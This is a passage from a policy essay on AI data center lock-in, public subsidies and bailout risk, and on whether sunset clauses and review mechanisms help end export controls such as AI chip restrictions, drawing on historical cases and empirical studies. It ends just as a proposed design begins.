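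The length of Oracle's new data center leases matters more here than their size. Oracle expects the leases to start between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2029. Most have terms of 15 to 19 years, so the last will end in the 2040s. A company that signed such a lease because Hassabis expects AGI by about 2029 would find out fairly soon whether he was right, but would owe rent for more than a decade afterward either way. Oracle has warned investors that its leases may not match its contracts with customers, who could leave long before the leases end.

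### What the public contributes

Public support takes several forms, and they differ in what happens to them if nobody acts.

| Form | Example | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Military bases and other federal sites | The company keeps the site until its lease ends |
| Permits | The permitting bill of December 2026 | Approvals stay valid once projects are built |
| Grants | $39 billion for chip factories under a 2022 law | Money already paid stays with the company, unless it breaks its terms |
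| Tax credit | 35 percent of the cost of chip factories begun by the end of 2026 | New projects stop qualifying, but those begun in time still do |
| Tax deduction | Full cost of new equipment in the first year, under a 2025 law | Continues with no end date |
| Loan | $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island | The borrower repays, or the government takes the loss |
| Equity | About 10 percent of Intel, for $8.9 billion | The government keeps the shares until it sells them |

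Only the tax credit has a real sunset clause, but that clause gives companies a reason to start construction before the deadline, whatever demand they expect.

Officials are offering more land every few months. Federal News Network's *Army offers its land to private companies for power plants, data centers* (2026) reports that the Army has opened nine installations to developers and wants a more reliable energy supply for its bases in return. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) reports a second motive, overcoming local opposition.

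The largest recent measure is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the House passed 249 to 176 on December 1 and sent to President Trump. According to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), it sets tighter deadlines for environmental reviews, exempts projects with little federal involvement, and generally gives opponents 150 days to challenge an approval in court. It should also make data centers pay for the energy they use. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls it a major boost for the AI boom, though it helps all kinds of power projects.

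Officials often cite the race when they justify this support. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 began by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson defended the permitting bill partly by arguing that the country is competing with China. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that when reporters asked Trump in June 2026 about government stakes in AI companies, he answered, "You make them a partnership in this revolution."

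None of these statements includes a date. If they did, the argument would support far fewer projects. Environmental reviews for big projects now often take five years or more. If the new law cut that to two, a power plant proposed in early 2027 would start construction in 2029, by which time the AI that Hassabis expects would have arrived. Someone who accepts that date should care almost only about sites that open in the next two years. The bill may still be good policy because the country needs power lines anyway, but then supporters should defend it on those grounds.

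### How a project becomes hard to stop

Money that a company has already spent and cannot recover is a *sunk cost*. A sensible owner ignores it and compares only the costs and revenue still to come. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, put the amount already spent above $1 trillion in July, and politicians will surely cite such figures as a reason to carry on. That argument is a mistake. But lock-in can develop without anybody making it:

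1. Each month of construction reduces the cost of finishing, so the project needs less revenue to be worth completing.
2. A finished site has to earn only enough to cover electricity, staff and repairs.
3. Leases and power contracts carry exit penalties, so stopping costs money too.
4. Suppliers build for one customer. The Three Mile Island reactor is returning to service because Microsoft agreed to buy its power for 20 years, and a new line or gas plant beside a remote data center may have no other large buyer at all.
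5. Lenders, local governments and public agencies come to rely on the project and ask for its rescue if it gets into trouble.

In July 2026, the Department of Energy promised western Kentucky about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones from a project to power AI (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). With about 13 temporary jobs for every permanent one, local support would peak during construction, which is also when officials might want to reconsider.

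To illustrate the first two steps, suppose a site costs $10 billion to build and $3 billion to run over its life, and the owner forecasts $18 billion of revenue (all in present values). The expected profit is $5 billion. After the owner has spent half of the construction money, the revenue forecast falls to $9 billion.

- Starting the project now would lose $4 billion (9 − 3 − 10).
- Finishing it gains $1 billion (9 − 3 − 5).

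So the owner should finish. The project as a whole will lose $4 billion, but abandoning it would lose the $5 billion already spent. In general, the revenue that justifies going on depends on the stage:

| Stage | Costs still to come | Revenue needed | Share of original forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not started | $13 billion | $13 billion | 72% |
| Half built | $8 billion | $8 billion | 44% |
| Finished | $3 billion | $3 billion | 17% |

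The owner of a finished site would keep it running even if the original forecast turned out to be almost six times too high. A busy site is therefore weak evidence that building it was justified.

Exit penalties and resale values change these thresholds. A $1 billion penalty for stopping lowers the middle one to $7 billion. If the owner could instead sell the half-built site for $2 billion, the threshold would rise to $10 billion and the owner should stop. Resale is the most natural remedy for lock-in, but it works badly in a general slump because the companies that would normally buy the site are trying to sell their own.

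The same calculation applies to a government that has paid for part of a site. Its best chance to act on a new forecast comes before construction starts, as the case of the 600 Minuteman missiles already on order in 1961 also suggests. Reviewers who assess a three-year project after two years will usually conclude, correctly, that it should continue.

### Who pays if demand disappoints

Losses fall first on shareholders, then on lenders and landlords. The lenders include ordinary savers, since Alphabet, Oracle and Meta sold more than $70 billion of bonds within weeks in late 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Suppliers may take on some risk too. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*, reported that Nvidia was considering a guarantee for OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio, along with $350 billion in financing for chips. Critics called the arrangement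 circular because Nvidia would both guarantee the debt and sell the chips. If demand fell, it would lose money and sales at the same time.

Other electricity customers are in a weaker position because they never chose to invest. A utility that builds lines for a data center normally recovers the cost from everyone's bills over decades. If the data center closes early, households keep paying for equipment that nobody needs, which economists call a *stranded asset*.

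In July 2025, Ohio's regulators adopted a special tariff for the utility AEP Ohio. A new data center that needs more than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity it asked for, even if it uses less. For example, a company that reserved 100 megawatts and used 40 would pay for 85. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including four years in which the site builds up to full demand, and an owner who cancels owes an exit fee.

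The tariff reduced requests for capacity before anyone had to pay an exit fee. Developers had asked AEP Ohio for about 30 gigawatts of new capacity, but the figure fell to about 13 once they had to commit money. More than half of the forecast demand had apparently come from projects that were speculative or that several utilities were counting at once. Charging for a place in the queue can help a government learn how much demand is real.

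However, AEP Ohio operates power lines and does not own the power plants that serve these customers, so the tariff does little about the cost of surplus plants. Twelve years is also much shorter than the life of a transmission line. A minimum payment helps only if the company that owes it can pay, so the regulators also required developers to show that they could.

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to borrow for data centers. She withdrew the word within a day, and chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. Later that month, he warned that a reversal in AI investment could cause a recession and that the country "can't afford to go backwards". The People United's campaign letter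 *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires* treats such remarks as evidence that the industry expects a rescue.

A guarantee can do harm even if the government never has to rescue a large company. Suppose the half-built site in the earlier example still needs $5 billion, but now has an even chance of earning $8 billion after running costs or nothing. On average it earns $4 billion, so the owner should stop. If the government guarantees a loan for $4 billion of the remaining cost, secured only on the site, the owner puts in only $1 billion. Ignoring interest, the owner has an even chance of keeping $4 billion after repaying the loan, for an average gain of $1 billion. Taxpayers have an even chance of losing $4 billion, an average loss of $2 billion. The owner therefore finishes a site that is worth less than the cost of finishing it.

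Both the left and the right oppose guarantees. Horowitz (2026), in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, warns conservative readers of a repeat of 2008, and the Revolving Door Project, in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), asks Democrats to rule out public money under any circumstances. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare for bailout demands before a crash. This is good advice because a government will hear only about the harm of doing nothing during a crash. But a pledge does not bind the next Congress, and a rule requiring lenders to bear a set share of any loss would be harder to set aside.

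Some critics think the bailout has already begun. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, which give companies cash or credit guarantees, and covert ones, which help companies through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. They classify the permitting bill as a covert bailout, along with the Securities and Exchange Commission's decision in the summer of 2026 to exempt certain data center bonds from important rules.

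The label fits the bonds better than the permits. Looser rules for the bonds make it easier to spread risky debt through the financial system, which increases the number of people who would need rescuing. Faster permits do not shift existing losses onto anyone else, and they lower costs for solar farms as well as AI companies. But they add to lock-in, because more projects reach the point where finishing them is the rational choice.

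### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

Congress has ended a large program of this kind before. After the oil shock of 1979, most forecasters expected prices to keep rising. In June 1980, President Carter signed a law creating the US Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help private companies make oil and gas from coal and shale. The targets were 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992, and Congress planned to spend as much as $88 billion, starting with about $20 billion.

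Synthetic fuel was expensive, so the program made sense only if oil became expensive too. Instead, the average price of imported crude fell from about $37 a barrel in 1981 to about $27 in 1985. In May 1982 Exxon abandoned the Colony shale project in western Colorado, and more than 2,000 people lost their jobs. Congress took back part of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's money in 1984 and most of the rest in December 1985, and the corporation closed in April 1986. The law had allowed it to make new awards until 1992, so Congress acted more than six years before the sunset clause would have taken effect.

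This was possible partly because anyone could check the forecast against the price of oil, which newspapers printed every day. There is no such price for the arrival of very powerful AI. It also helped that the corporation relied heavily on price guarantees, which cost nothing until a plant produced fuel. The corporation promised up to $120 million to the Cool Water plant in California and $620 million to a Dow plant in Louisiana, small sums compared with the planned $88 billion. And because companies like Exxon left early, there were few finished plants, and few workers or lenders to defend them.

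Politics and poor management also helped end the program. The Reagan administration had never liked it and wanted to cut the deficit. Some of the corporation's senior officials resigned over conflicts of interest, and for part of 1984 it had too few directors to make awards. A popular and well-managed agency with the same failed forecast might have lasted much longer.

The exit still cost the government money. It had separately guaranteed loans for the Great Plains plant in North Dakota, which turns coal into gas and cost about $2.1 billion. In August 1985, after the Energy Department refused further aid, the owners abandoned the plant, and the government had to repay about $1.5 billion. It sold the plant in 1988 for $85 million and a share of future profits. Price guarantees the corporation had already signed stayed in force after it closed, since ending a program does not cancel its contracts.

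Oil did not pass $100 a barrel until 2008, 22 years after the corporation closed. Supporters of synthetic fuel could then say that the forecast had only been late, but keeping a large industry going for that long, on the chance that prices would eventually justify it, would have cost far more than the program lost.

### Whether data centers keep their value

The Great Plains plant still makes gas. Its new owner paid a small fraction of its construction cost, so it could run the plant at a profit when the original owners could not. Defenders of AI infrastructure similarly expect data centers to be useful even if very powerful AI comes late. Companies already pay for ordinary AI services and cloud computing, and the country needs more electricity anyway.

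This is largely true of buildings, grid connections and power plants, which last for decades, but much less true of chips. Chips and other computing equipment account for well over half the cost of a new AI data center. In 2025 the largest cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over five or six years, but the investor Michael Burry argued that two or three would be more honest. Lair (2026), in *Big Tech Spent Over $1 Trillion on AI*, thinks the choice of depreciation schedule will determine whether the spending appears to pay off.

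The leading chip's TPP has grown about threefold every two years, which allows a rough test of a six-year depreciation schedule. Under that schedule, a four-year-old chip is still worth a third of its price on paper, but it has only a ninth of the leading chip's computing power. Its market value probably lies between a ninth and a third of its price, because part of the growth in TPP comes from counting less precise arithmetic and because customers will rent old chips when they can't get new ones. The hourly rent for an H100 fell from about $8 in 2023 to between $2 and $3 in 2025, faster than a six-year schedule implies, but the chip was still earning money.

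Suppose a company buys chips in 2027 for AI that it expects in 2029, and the AI arrives in 2034. By then the chips are seven years old and have about 2 percent of the leading chip's computing power. They may have paid for themselves through ordinary work, and then the forecasting error did no harm. If ordinary demand was too weak for that, the company has lost money on them and must buy new ones. The reply therefore works for a company that has enough customers today. It does not justify government subsidies for chips ahead of demand, because the old chips would be nearly useless in the race they were bought for.

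Fast depreciation does at least loosen the lock-in. If $6 billion of the $10 billion site went on chips, the owner must decide after five or six years whether to spend a similar amount on new ones. To justify that spending, the site must be expected to earn much more than its running costs, so the owner has to look at the forecast again. Governments could copy this by offering any support for computing equipment one generation at a time. They get no such chance to reconsider with power lines and plants, so before paying for one, officials should ask whether the region would need it without the AI.

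## What the cases share, and what studies of sunset laws have measured

The cases so far range from a three-month ban on one chip to an embargo that has continued for almost 35 years after its original reason ended. The table compares them and adds the European Union's sanctions on Russia. It omits the AI capability triggers because none has yet ended or loosened a government measure.

| Case | Revision tool | Default | Who could end it | Did its reason fail? | Time until it ended or changed |
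|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman build-up | Yearly budget, in effect a scheduled review | Missiles already bought stay | President and Congress | Yes, by September 1961 | 3 years to settle on 1,000 missiles, against an earlier goal of 540 |
| Export controls after their statute lapsed | Sunset clause, then yearly emergencies | Controls end unless the president acts | President, or Congress over a veto | No, but Congress filled the legal gap in 2018 | 17 years to a new statute; emergency still in force |
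| Jackson–Vanik and Russia | Exit condition | Continues | Congress | Yes, by 1994 | 18 years |
| Cuba embargo | None until 1996, then exit conditions | Continues | Mostly the president until 1996, then Congress | Yes, in 1991 | Still in force |
| Supercomputer limits | Delegated power to adjust | Limit stays fixed | President, after a wait from 1997 | Repeatedly | Up to 3.5 years per limit; 11 years to replace the unit |
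| Commercial satellites | None | Continues | Congress | Largely, according to a 2012 report | 14 years from the start, under a year from the report |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | Sunset clause and yearly budget | New awards stop in 1992 | Congress | Yes, as oil prices fell after 1981 | About 5 years |
| Three Patriot Act powers | Sunset clause | End, except for old investigations | Congress, by not renewing | Disputed | Expired after up to 18 years |
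| Section 702 | Sunset clause | Ends once court approval runs out | Congress, by not renewing | Disputed | Expired after 18 years |
| H20 ban | Delegated power to adjust | Continues | President or BIS | Officials did not say so | 3 months |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Delegated power to adjust | Continues | President or BIS | Nobody tested it | 4 months to non-enforcement, 22 to repeal of most of it |
| EU sanctions on Russia | Six-month sunset clause | End | Any member government | No | Every renewal passed through 2025 |

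The cases in the table are not a random sample, and long-lived restrictions attract attention, so the table can't show how often a measure stays in force after the reason for it has gone. It is more useful for testing explanations, because a single clear exception can count against an explanation.

### Why measures outlast their reasons

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the ratchet effect occurs because, after a crisis, people are used to the new powers, and the agencies and legal precedents remain. The Minuteman force fits this thesis, and so do the Patriot Act powers in 2015, when Congress stopped the bulk collection of phone records but restored the rest. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which came out of an oil crisis, does not fit because it disappeared completely. Jackson–Vanik lasted for decades without growing. The thesis describes a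 common pattern but doesn't predict which measures will follow it.

An experiment supports one part of Higgs's account, that people get used to powers. In *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (2020), Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues asked 1,206 Jewish Israelis about letting the security service use physical interrogation methods on Jewish terrorism suspects. When the policy was new, 59.2 percent approved it, and when it already existed, 74.8 percent approved its extension. Whether it had existed for six months or five years made no significant difference. The researchers gave no information about whether the policy had worked, so respondents may have guessed, reasonably but without evidence, that it had worked because it was still in place.

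Another explanation is that too many people can block a repeal. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) recounts an early argument for expiry dates by Elbridge Gerry, a member of the first US Congress, who warned that a law with no end date would let the president or a single house prevent its repeal. The table partly supports Gerry. Restrictions that only Congress could lift lasted 14 years or more, while presidents and agencies usually changed the ones they controlled within four. But for four years after the Soviet collapse, presidents could have lifted most of the Cuba embargo alone and did not. Congress also closed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation long before its end date. So needing more people to agree slows down a disputed change, but it doesn't explain why someone who could act alone leaves a measure in place.

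A single department can block a removal from the Entity List. The Hinrich Foundation's *Optimizing export controls for critical and emerging technologies* (2024), which summarizes a CSIS report, puts removals at only about seven a year since 2008. The number of Chinese entries rose from 218 in 2018 to 787 at the end of 2023, according to BIS (2024). By September 2025 the list covered more than 3,400 entities, according to the data company Kharon, and clearing it at seven removals a year would take almost 500 years.

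The only company removed in 2025 was Arrow China Electronics Trading, part of an American distributor, which BIS had listed a month earlier. The Federal Register (2025) cites new information about the company's links to other listed names, and promises of better compliance. BIS was correcting a recent addition, not removing an old one that had lost its purpose. The committee is supposed to review the list every year, but the reviews had apparently stopped, since CSIS recommended restarting them. CSIS also wanted BIS to stop controlling life jackets and fire extinguishers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Remove Outdated Export Controls, Trim Entity List, Think Tank Says* (2023).

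When BIS stops adding names to the Entity List, the names already on it stay restricted. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, found that BIS added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but added none between October 2025 and late June 2026. They point out that a frozen list loses value because smugglers move to new intermediaries.

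BIS also keeps an Unverified List, for companies whose honesty it has been unable to check. A company can leave by passing an inspection, and in December 2022 BIS announced a net removal of 25 Chinese companies after inspections that China's government had helped arrange. Being on this list has milder consequences, so officials risk less by removing a name, but it probably also helps that there is a test companies can pass.

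Groups that gain from a measure have a reason to defend it. The Cato Institute's *Sunrises without Sunsets* makes this argument about regulation in general and counts the agencies themselves among the beneficiaries. The Air Force, for example, defended the Minuteman program, while the Synthetic Fuels Corporation had few defenders and did not last. But hardly any American gained from keeping Jackson–Vanik on Russia, and Congress still took 18 years to lift it, acting when American exporters stood to lose from it. Nvidia's losses similarly gave it a reason to fight the H20 ban. The table suggests that a restriction without a strong American opponent can last almost as well as one with strong supporters.

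Officials may also expect more blame for lifting a control than for keeping it. If a rival misuses a chip after the government has relaxed a rule, critics can name the official who signed the change. The harm from an outdated rule is spread over many companies and years, and no official has to sign anything to keep the rule in place. This explanation is hard to test because officials can act on the fear of blame before anyone is blamed. If it is right, officials should loosen a control when they can show something in return, and the record fits fairly well. Congress released Russia from Jackson–Vanik in a bill that also punished Russian officials, and the government suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for rare earths. Section 702 is a partial exception because Congress let it expire despite warnings of disaster, though most of the collection continued.

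New reasons can also replace old ones. The Minuteman force, the Cuba embargo and the 2001 emergency all acquired new purposes, and so did the Entity List. The government broadened the list's mission in 2008 and, according to Moloney (2025), has used it for "novel" kinds of control since the 2010s. A new reason can be a good one, but it does the most damage when supporters never have to admit that the first reason failed, because then nobody compares the measure with others that would serve the new purpose better.

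No single cause explains every case in the table. Veto points and the default best explain how long a contested change takes, and the lack of an American opponent seems to explain why uncontested changes make little progress.

### When one government can end a measure

The EU's economic sanctions on Russia, which date from July 2014, last six months at a time, and all member governments must agree to each renewal. A single government can therefore end them by refusing, whereas a veto usually keeps an existing policy in place. Even so, every renewal through 2025 passed.

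Hungary still gained from threatening to block renewals. In January 2025 its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, held up a renewal of sanctions until the European Commission gave assurances about energy supplies. In March, Hungary threatened to block the renewal of a separate list of more than 2,000 people and organizations, and the EU dropped four people from it. The expiry date gave Hungary bargaining power, but the bargaining had little to do with whether the sanctions were working or were still justified.

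About €210 billion of the Russian central bank's money was subject to the same six-month cycle. In late 2025 EU governments were considering a loan to Ukraine backed by these frozen assets, which would have been very risky if one government could release them by blocking the next renewal. On December 12 they adopted a separate ban on returning the money under Article 122 of an EU treaty, which covers serious economic difficulties. The article requires only a qualified majority, meaning 55 percent of governments representing 65 percent of the population. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the ban. A week later EU leaders decided to fund the loan by joint borrowing instead, but the new freeze stayed in place.

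The US government had done much the same with its export controls in 2001. The EU moved only one measure, though, and set conditions for ending it, including compensation for Ukraine. The rest of the economic sanctions kept their six-month expiry dates. When a sunset clause gives every participant a veto over renewal, participants have a strong incentive to escape the clause once a lapse would do serious harm.

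### The argument over temporary laws

Gersen gives the main case for temporary laws. When a law expires, legislators can use what they have learned since passing it, and the work of deciding is spread over several years. Supporters must also win another vote to keep the law. Alexander Hamilton used this last argument to defend the two-year limit that the US Constitution puts on army funding. Legislators would have to vote on the army in public at least every two years, and opponents could warn the public each time. Gersen recommends a presumption in favor of temporary laws for newly recognized risks, though he concedes that legislators might examine a renewal less carefully than a new law.

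Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, replies that Congress makes its own rules and evades them under pressure. Her main evidence is the tax code. Official estimates of a tax cut's cost leave out the years after its expiry date, so a sunset clause makes the cut look cheaper even if everyone expects Congress to extend it. Congress's tax staff listed 18 provisions due to expire in 1990 and 69 in 2010. Kysar adds that repeated deadlines make planning harder and let legislators extract favors from whoever depends on a renewal. She wants a presumption against temporary laws.

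They disagree less about security policy than this suggests. Kysar says her presumption should be weaker for emergencies and experiments, and a chip control based on an uncertain forecast has features of both. But she still doubts that lawmakers will learn from a trial period, because she thinks interest groups often keep them from using the information it produces. Manns (2025), in *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, tries to address such doubts by making a regulation's survival depend on a later review of its costs and benefits. Manns proposes a pilot study first, which is sensible given how little anyone has measured.

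### Whether an expiry date helps a bill pass

If a sunset clause wins over opponents, it could make a forecast-dependent policy easier to adopt as well as easier to end. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, studied a random sample of 1,025 bills from the Congress of 2007–2009. About 31 percent of the bills had a time limit, and 13 percent of those became law, compared with 5 percent of permanent bills.

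The raw gap doesn't show that sunset clauses cause bills to pass, because sponsors might add them to bills in trouble, or use them mostly in routine bills that would pass anyway. Fagan and Bilgel therefore used the number of children a legislator has as an *instrument*, a factor that influences the choice of a sunset clause but should not otherwise affect a bill's chances. They estimated an average effect of 60 percent, and of about 20 percent for the bills that actually had a sunset clause.

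The study's weak point is its instrument, because legislators with large families may differ from others in age, party or seniority, and any of these could affect whether their bills pass. Going by the percentages, only 75 to 80 bills in the sample became law, which is few for a method that needs large samples. The study gives some reason to think that expiry dates help bills pass, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

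Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, ran a survey experiment to see whether sunset clauses change people's minds. They randomly assigned 1,639 US adults to read about one proposed law on drug overdoses or public health insurance. The law was liberal, conservative or neutral, and it came in one of three forms:

- It had no expiry date.
- It expired after five years unless Congress renewed it.
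- It expired after five years unless the health department certified that it had worked.

Neither kind of expiry date increased support overall. Both increased support for conservative laws, mainly because liberals became more willing to accept them, but conservatives did not become more willing to accept liberal laws. The certificate did not change support, although it tied the law's survival to evidence. Underhill and Ayres warn that their groups of liberals and conservatives were too small for firm conclusions and that they did not correct for multiple tests. The participants were ordinary adults answering an online survey, who could not trade a vote for a sunset clause as legislators can. The result is therefore compatible with Fagan and Bilgel's if sunset clauses work mostly through bargaining.

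People may also respond to a time limit only when they can compare it with something else. In another experiment by Motsenok and colleagues, 395 people could reject the interrogation policy, approve it for one of three limited periods, or approve it permanently. Of these, 38.7 percent rejected it, 43.8 percent chose a limited period, and 17.5 percent chose permanence. A separate sample first considered the policy without a time limit, and 52.6 percent approved it. The comparison between the samples is rough, but total approval was about 9 points higher when people could choose a limit, and approval of a permanent policy was about 35 points lower.

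The researchers emphasize the danger that temporary measures will win over people who would otherwise refuse, and about 11 percent of those who rejected the unlimited policy did then accept it for six months. But the larger shift was away from permanence. Whether this shift protects anyone depends on what happens at renewal, and the first experiment suggests that the policy will have an advantage at that point.

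### Whether temporary laws expire, and whether anyone learns

In Israel's parliament, the Knesset, temporary laws rose from 3.49 percent of all laws passed in the first Knesset to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth, which sat from 2013 to 2015. Bar-Siman-Tov, in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, reports that most of the temporary laws in his study expired, contrary to the common belief that such laws nearly always become permanent. But his findings challenged the idea that legislators use temporary laws to experiment and learn.

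A law can therefore end on time because its subject has gone away, or because nobody remembered to renew it, without anyone finding out whether it worked. The US ban on certain assault weapons ended in 2004, when Congress let its ten-year term run out despite proposals to make it permanent.

Counterterrorism laws seem to do worse. Motsenok and colleagues summarize case studies by the legal scholars John Finn and John Ip, who found that legislatures often extended such laws without new information or much debate. When a law did end, the cause was usually politics outside the review. Section 702 fits this pattern closely, since its renewal failed in June 2026 amid a dispute over who should run the intelligence agencies.

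### What US states have measured

American states have the longest experience with regular sunset reviews. Colorado began in 1976, and most states followed. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes the process in Texas: an agency evaluates itself, staff of a special commission then make their own assessment, and the commission holds public hearings. The agency ends unless the legislature renews it.

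*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) collected 505 reviews from 11 states, mostly from 2005 to 2014. The states ended 104 of the boards or laws reviewed, or 21 percent. Ohio accounted for 79 of these because it reviews many small committees, and without Ohio the share falls to about 11 percent. Four of the 11 states ended nothing. But renewal often came with changes. Maryland, for example, abolished its board for electrolysis hair removal and moved its duties to a committee under the nursing board.

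The reviews save some money. Baugus and Bose cite an official Nevada study that credited the Texas reviews with saving $783.7 million over 27 years, at a cost of $28.6 million. They also cite a dissertation by Jonathan Waller, who found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than others, though the difference was not statistically significant.

*An Iridescent Sunset* (*Journal of Regulatory Economics*, 2025) makes a much larger claim. It applies two methods to data on US states from 1963 to 2022. One compares economic growth in states that adopted sunset laws with growth in states that had not, assuming the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The other, *synthetic control*, compares one state with a weighted mix of other states that matched it before the law. Quandt and Jones (2026), in the summary filed with their data, report that output per person rose by 59.8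 percent, or $14,000, using the first method. A later policy brief by Quandt for the Archbridge Institute puts the rise at about 27 percent, or $9,000, within ten years.

Both figures are far too large to take at face value. The savings in Texas come to less than $2 per resident a year. Sunset reviews could help the economy in ways that a state budget doesn't record, such as removing a rule that keeps people out of a trade, but hardly by thousands of dollars per resident. The most likely problem is the parallel-growth assumption. Colorado and Texas, for instance, adopted sunset laws when high oil prices were enriching both states. Quandt acknowledges in the brief that the average effect becomes much smaller when the comparison excludes poorly matched states, and that some groups of adopting states show negative effects.

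With synthetic control, only Tennessee had a robust gain, of about $3,000 per person. Since 1991, its administrative rules have expired within a year unless the legislature renews them. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* reports inconclusive results for New Hampshire and Utah. Because only one of a few states had a robust gain, something else that happened in Tennessee could explain it. Quandt also works for the Cicero Institute, which promotes sunset laws to state governments. That doesn't make his results wrong, but an independent replication would be valuable, and the published data make one possible.

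### How far the findings carry over to security policy

The size of the economic effects can't be applied to security policies. Nobody adopts a chip control to raise output per person, and a study of state growth can't show whether a control delayed a rival's weapons. The termination rate of 11 to 21 percent is only a slightly better guide, because many of the boards reviewed were small and had few defenders.

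State boards are also easier to review than security controls. Reviewers can count a board's licensees, read complaints and interview its members, while much of the evidence on a security control is secret or depends on what a foreign government would have done without it. Ending a security control by mistake is also harder to undo, because a state can reopen a licensing board but a government can't get back chips that were exported after a control lapsed. This is a reason for more caution about letting security controls expire, but supporters of renewal will make the same argument even if the original forecast has failed.

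Quandt's brief attributes the gains mainly to the first rounds of review, before agencies learned how to survive them and the process became routine. This finding probably does transfer to security policies, because security agencies have even more practice at defending their programs and control most of the evidence. The yearly renewals of the 2001 export control emergency became routine in much the same way.

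## A worked design for AI chip controls that can expire, tighten or loosen

Yearly renewals easily become routine when the officials who want a control also judge whether it is still needed. In 2009 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, proposed a stricter kind of renewal for export controls. The government never adopted it, but it is a good starting point for a chip control that can end when the forecast behind it proves wrong.

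### The 2009 proposal

The National Academies committee complained that officials regularly added items to the control lists but rarely took them off, according to Lab Manager's summary. *Beyond "Fortress America"* (2009), the committee's report, proposed that every item leave the lists at a set time each year unless officials could justify keeping it. Classified weapons would stay, as would items the Defense Department had a compelling reason to keep.

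The formal recommendation was narrower, covering only items that the United States controlled without its allies. To keep a control, officials would have to find every 12 months that removing it would present "a substantial risk to national security". The committee suggested starting with the 128 categories on the Commerce Department's list that were not on any multilateral list.

If an agency missed its deadline, a new coordinating center in the White House could have the item removed automatically. Companies and researchers could appeal a decision to keep an item. Three judges from a panel of seven would hear the case within 60 days and rule within another 30.

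The judges could have checked whether foreign companies already sold an item. They would have had more trouble reviewing a control that rests on a forecast, because the required finding was about the danger of lifting the control. Officials could find every year that lifting the control on AI chips would be dangerous, even if very powerful AI seemed further away each time.

The committee addressed the incoming Obama administration because Congress had failed to act, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Export Controls Now Threaten National Security, Panel Says*. President Obama started a reform that year. His national security adviser complained that the system "tries to protect too much", as Shaw reports in *WMD Nonproliferation*. The reform's four goals were a single licensing agency, control list, enforcement agency and computer system, but they did not include yearly expiry.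 Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, judge that the reform arguably missed all four, though it moved less sensitive parts off the munitions list.

Parts of the idea survive. Controls in BIS's 0Y521 class end after a year by default. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* adds that the government must work to get its allies to adopt the same control within three years. ECRA has a similar three-year period for emerging technologies. If a multilateral group has not adopted a proposed control by then, the responsible official "may determine" whether to continue it alone, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 50*. If the official makes no determination, the control apparently continues, whereas the committee's default was for it to end.

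### Planned adaptive regulation

A yearly deadline forces a decision but doesn't supply the evidence for it. *Planned adaptive regulation* tries to do both. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), defines it as a government committing, when it designs a policy, to reassess the policy periodically and to collect new information for that purpose. One speaker gave an example of what happens without these commitments. Regulators once required extra metal in cast parts because casting was poorly understood, and the requirement remains even though engineers now understand casting well.

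Governments often promise such reviews but seldom carry them out. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, examined 32 US initiatives for revising rules and found only five that both gathered new evidence and used it. In six other cases, an agency promised reviews every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that any had happened. The highway safety agency studied the effects of its old rules, but its staff knew of no case in which a study led to a change.

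The best of the five was the program for air pollution standards, which the law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review every five years. The agency has often been late and began several reviews only after lawsuits, but it has tightened some standards and relaxed others. In all five programs, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who write the rule. But for emerging technologies, BIS itself assesses how mature a technology is and whether foreign companies can supply it.

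*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends that AI policies include, from the start, ways to revise or withdraw them. A drafter can do this by naming each assumption behind the policy, a sign that it is failing, and a response to that sign. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) is more cautious about fixing the signs in advance. It points to advantages of open-ended standards that let regulators decide which information calls for action, partly because AI systems can change abruptly. But BIS already has that discretion over chip controls, and it has not connected any of its 11 major changes to a revised forecast. Triggers written in advance therefore seem worth trying, with some discretion left for surprises.

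### The design

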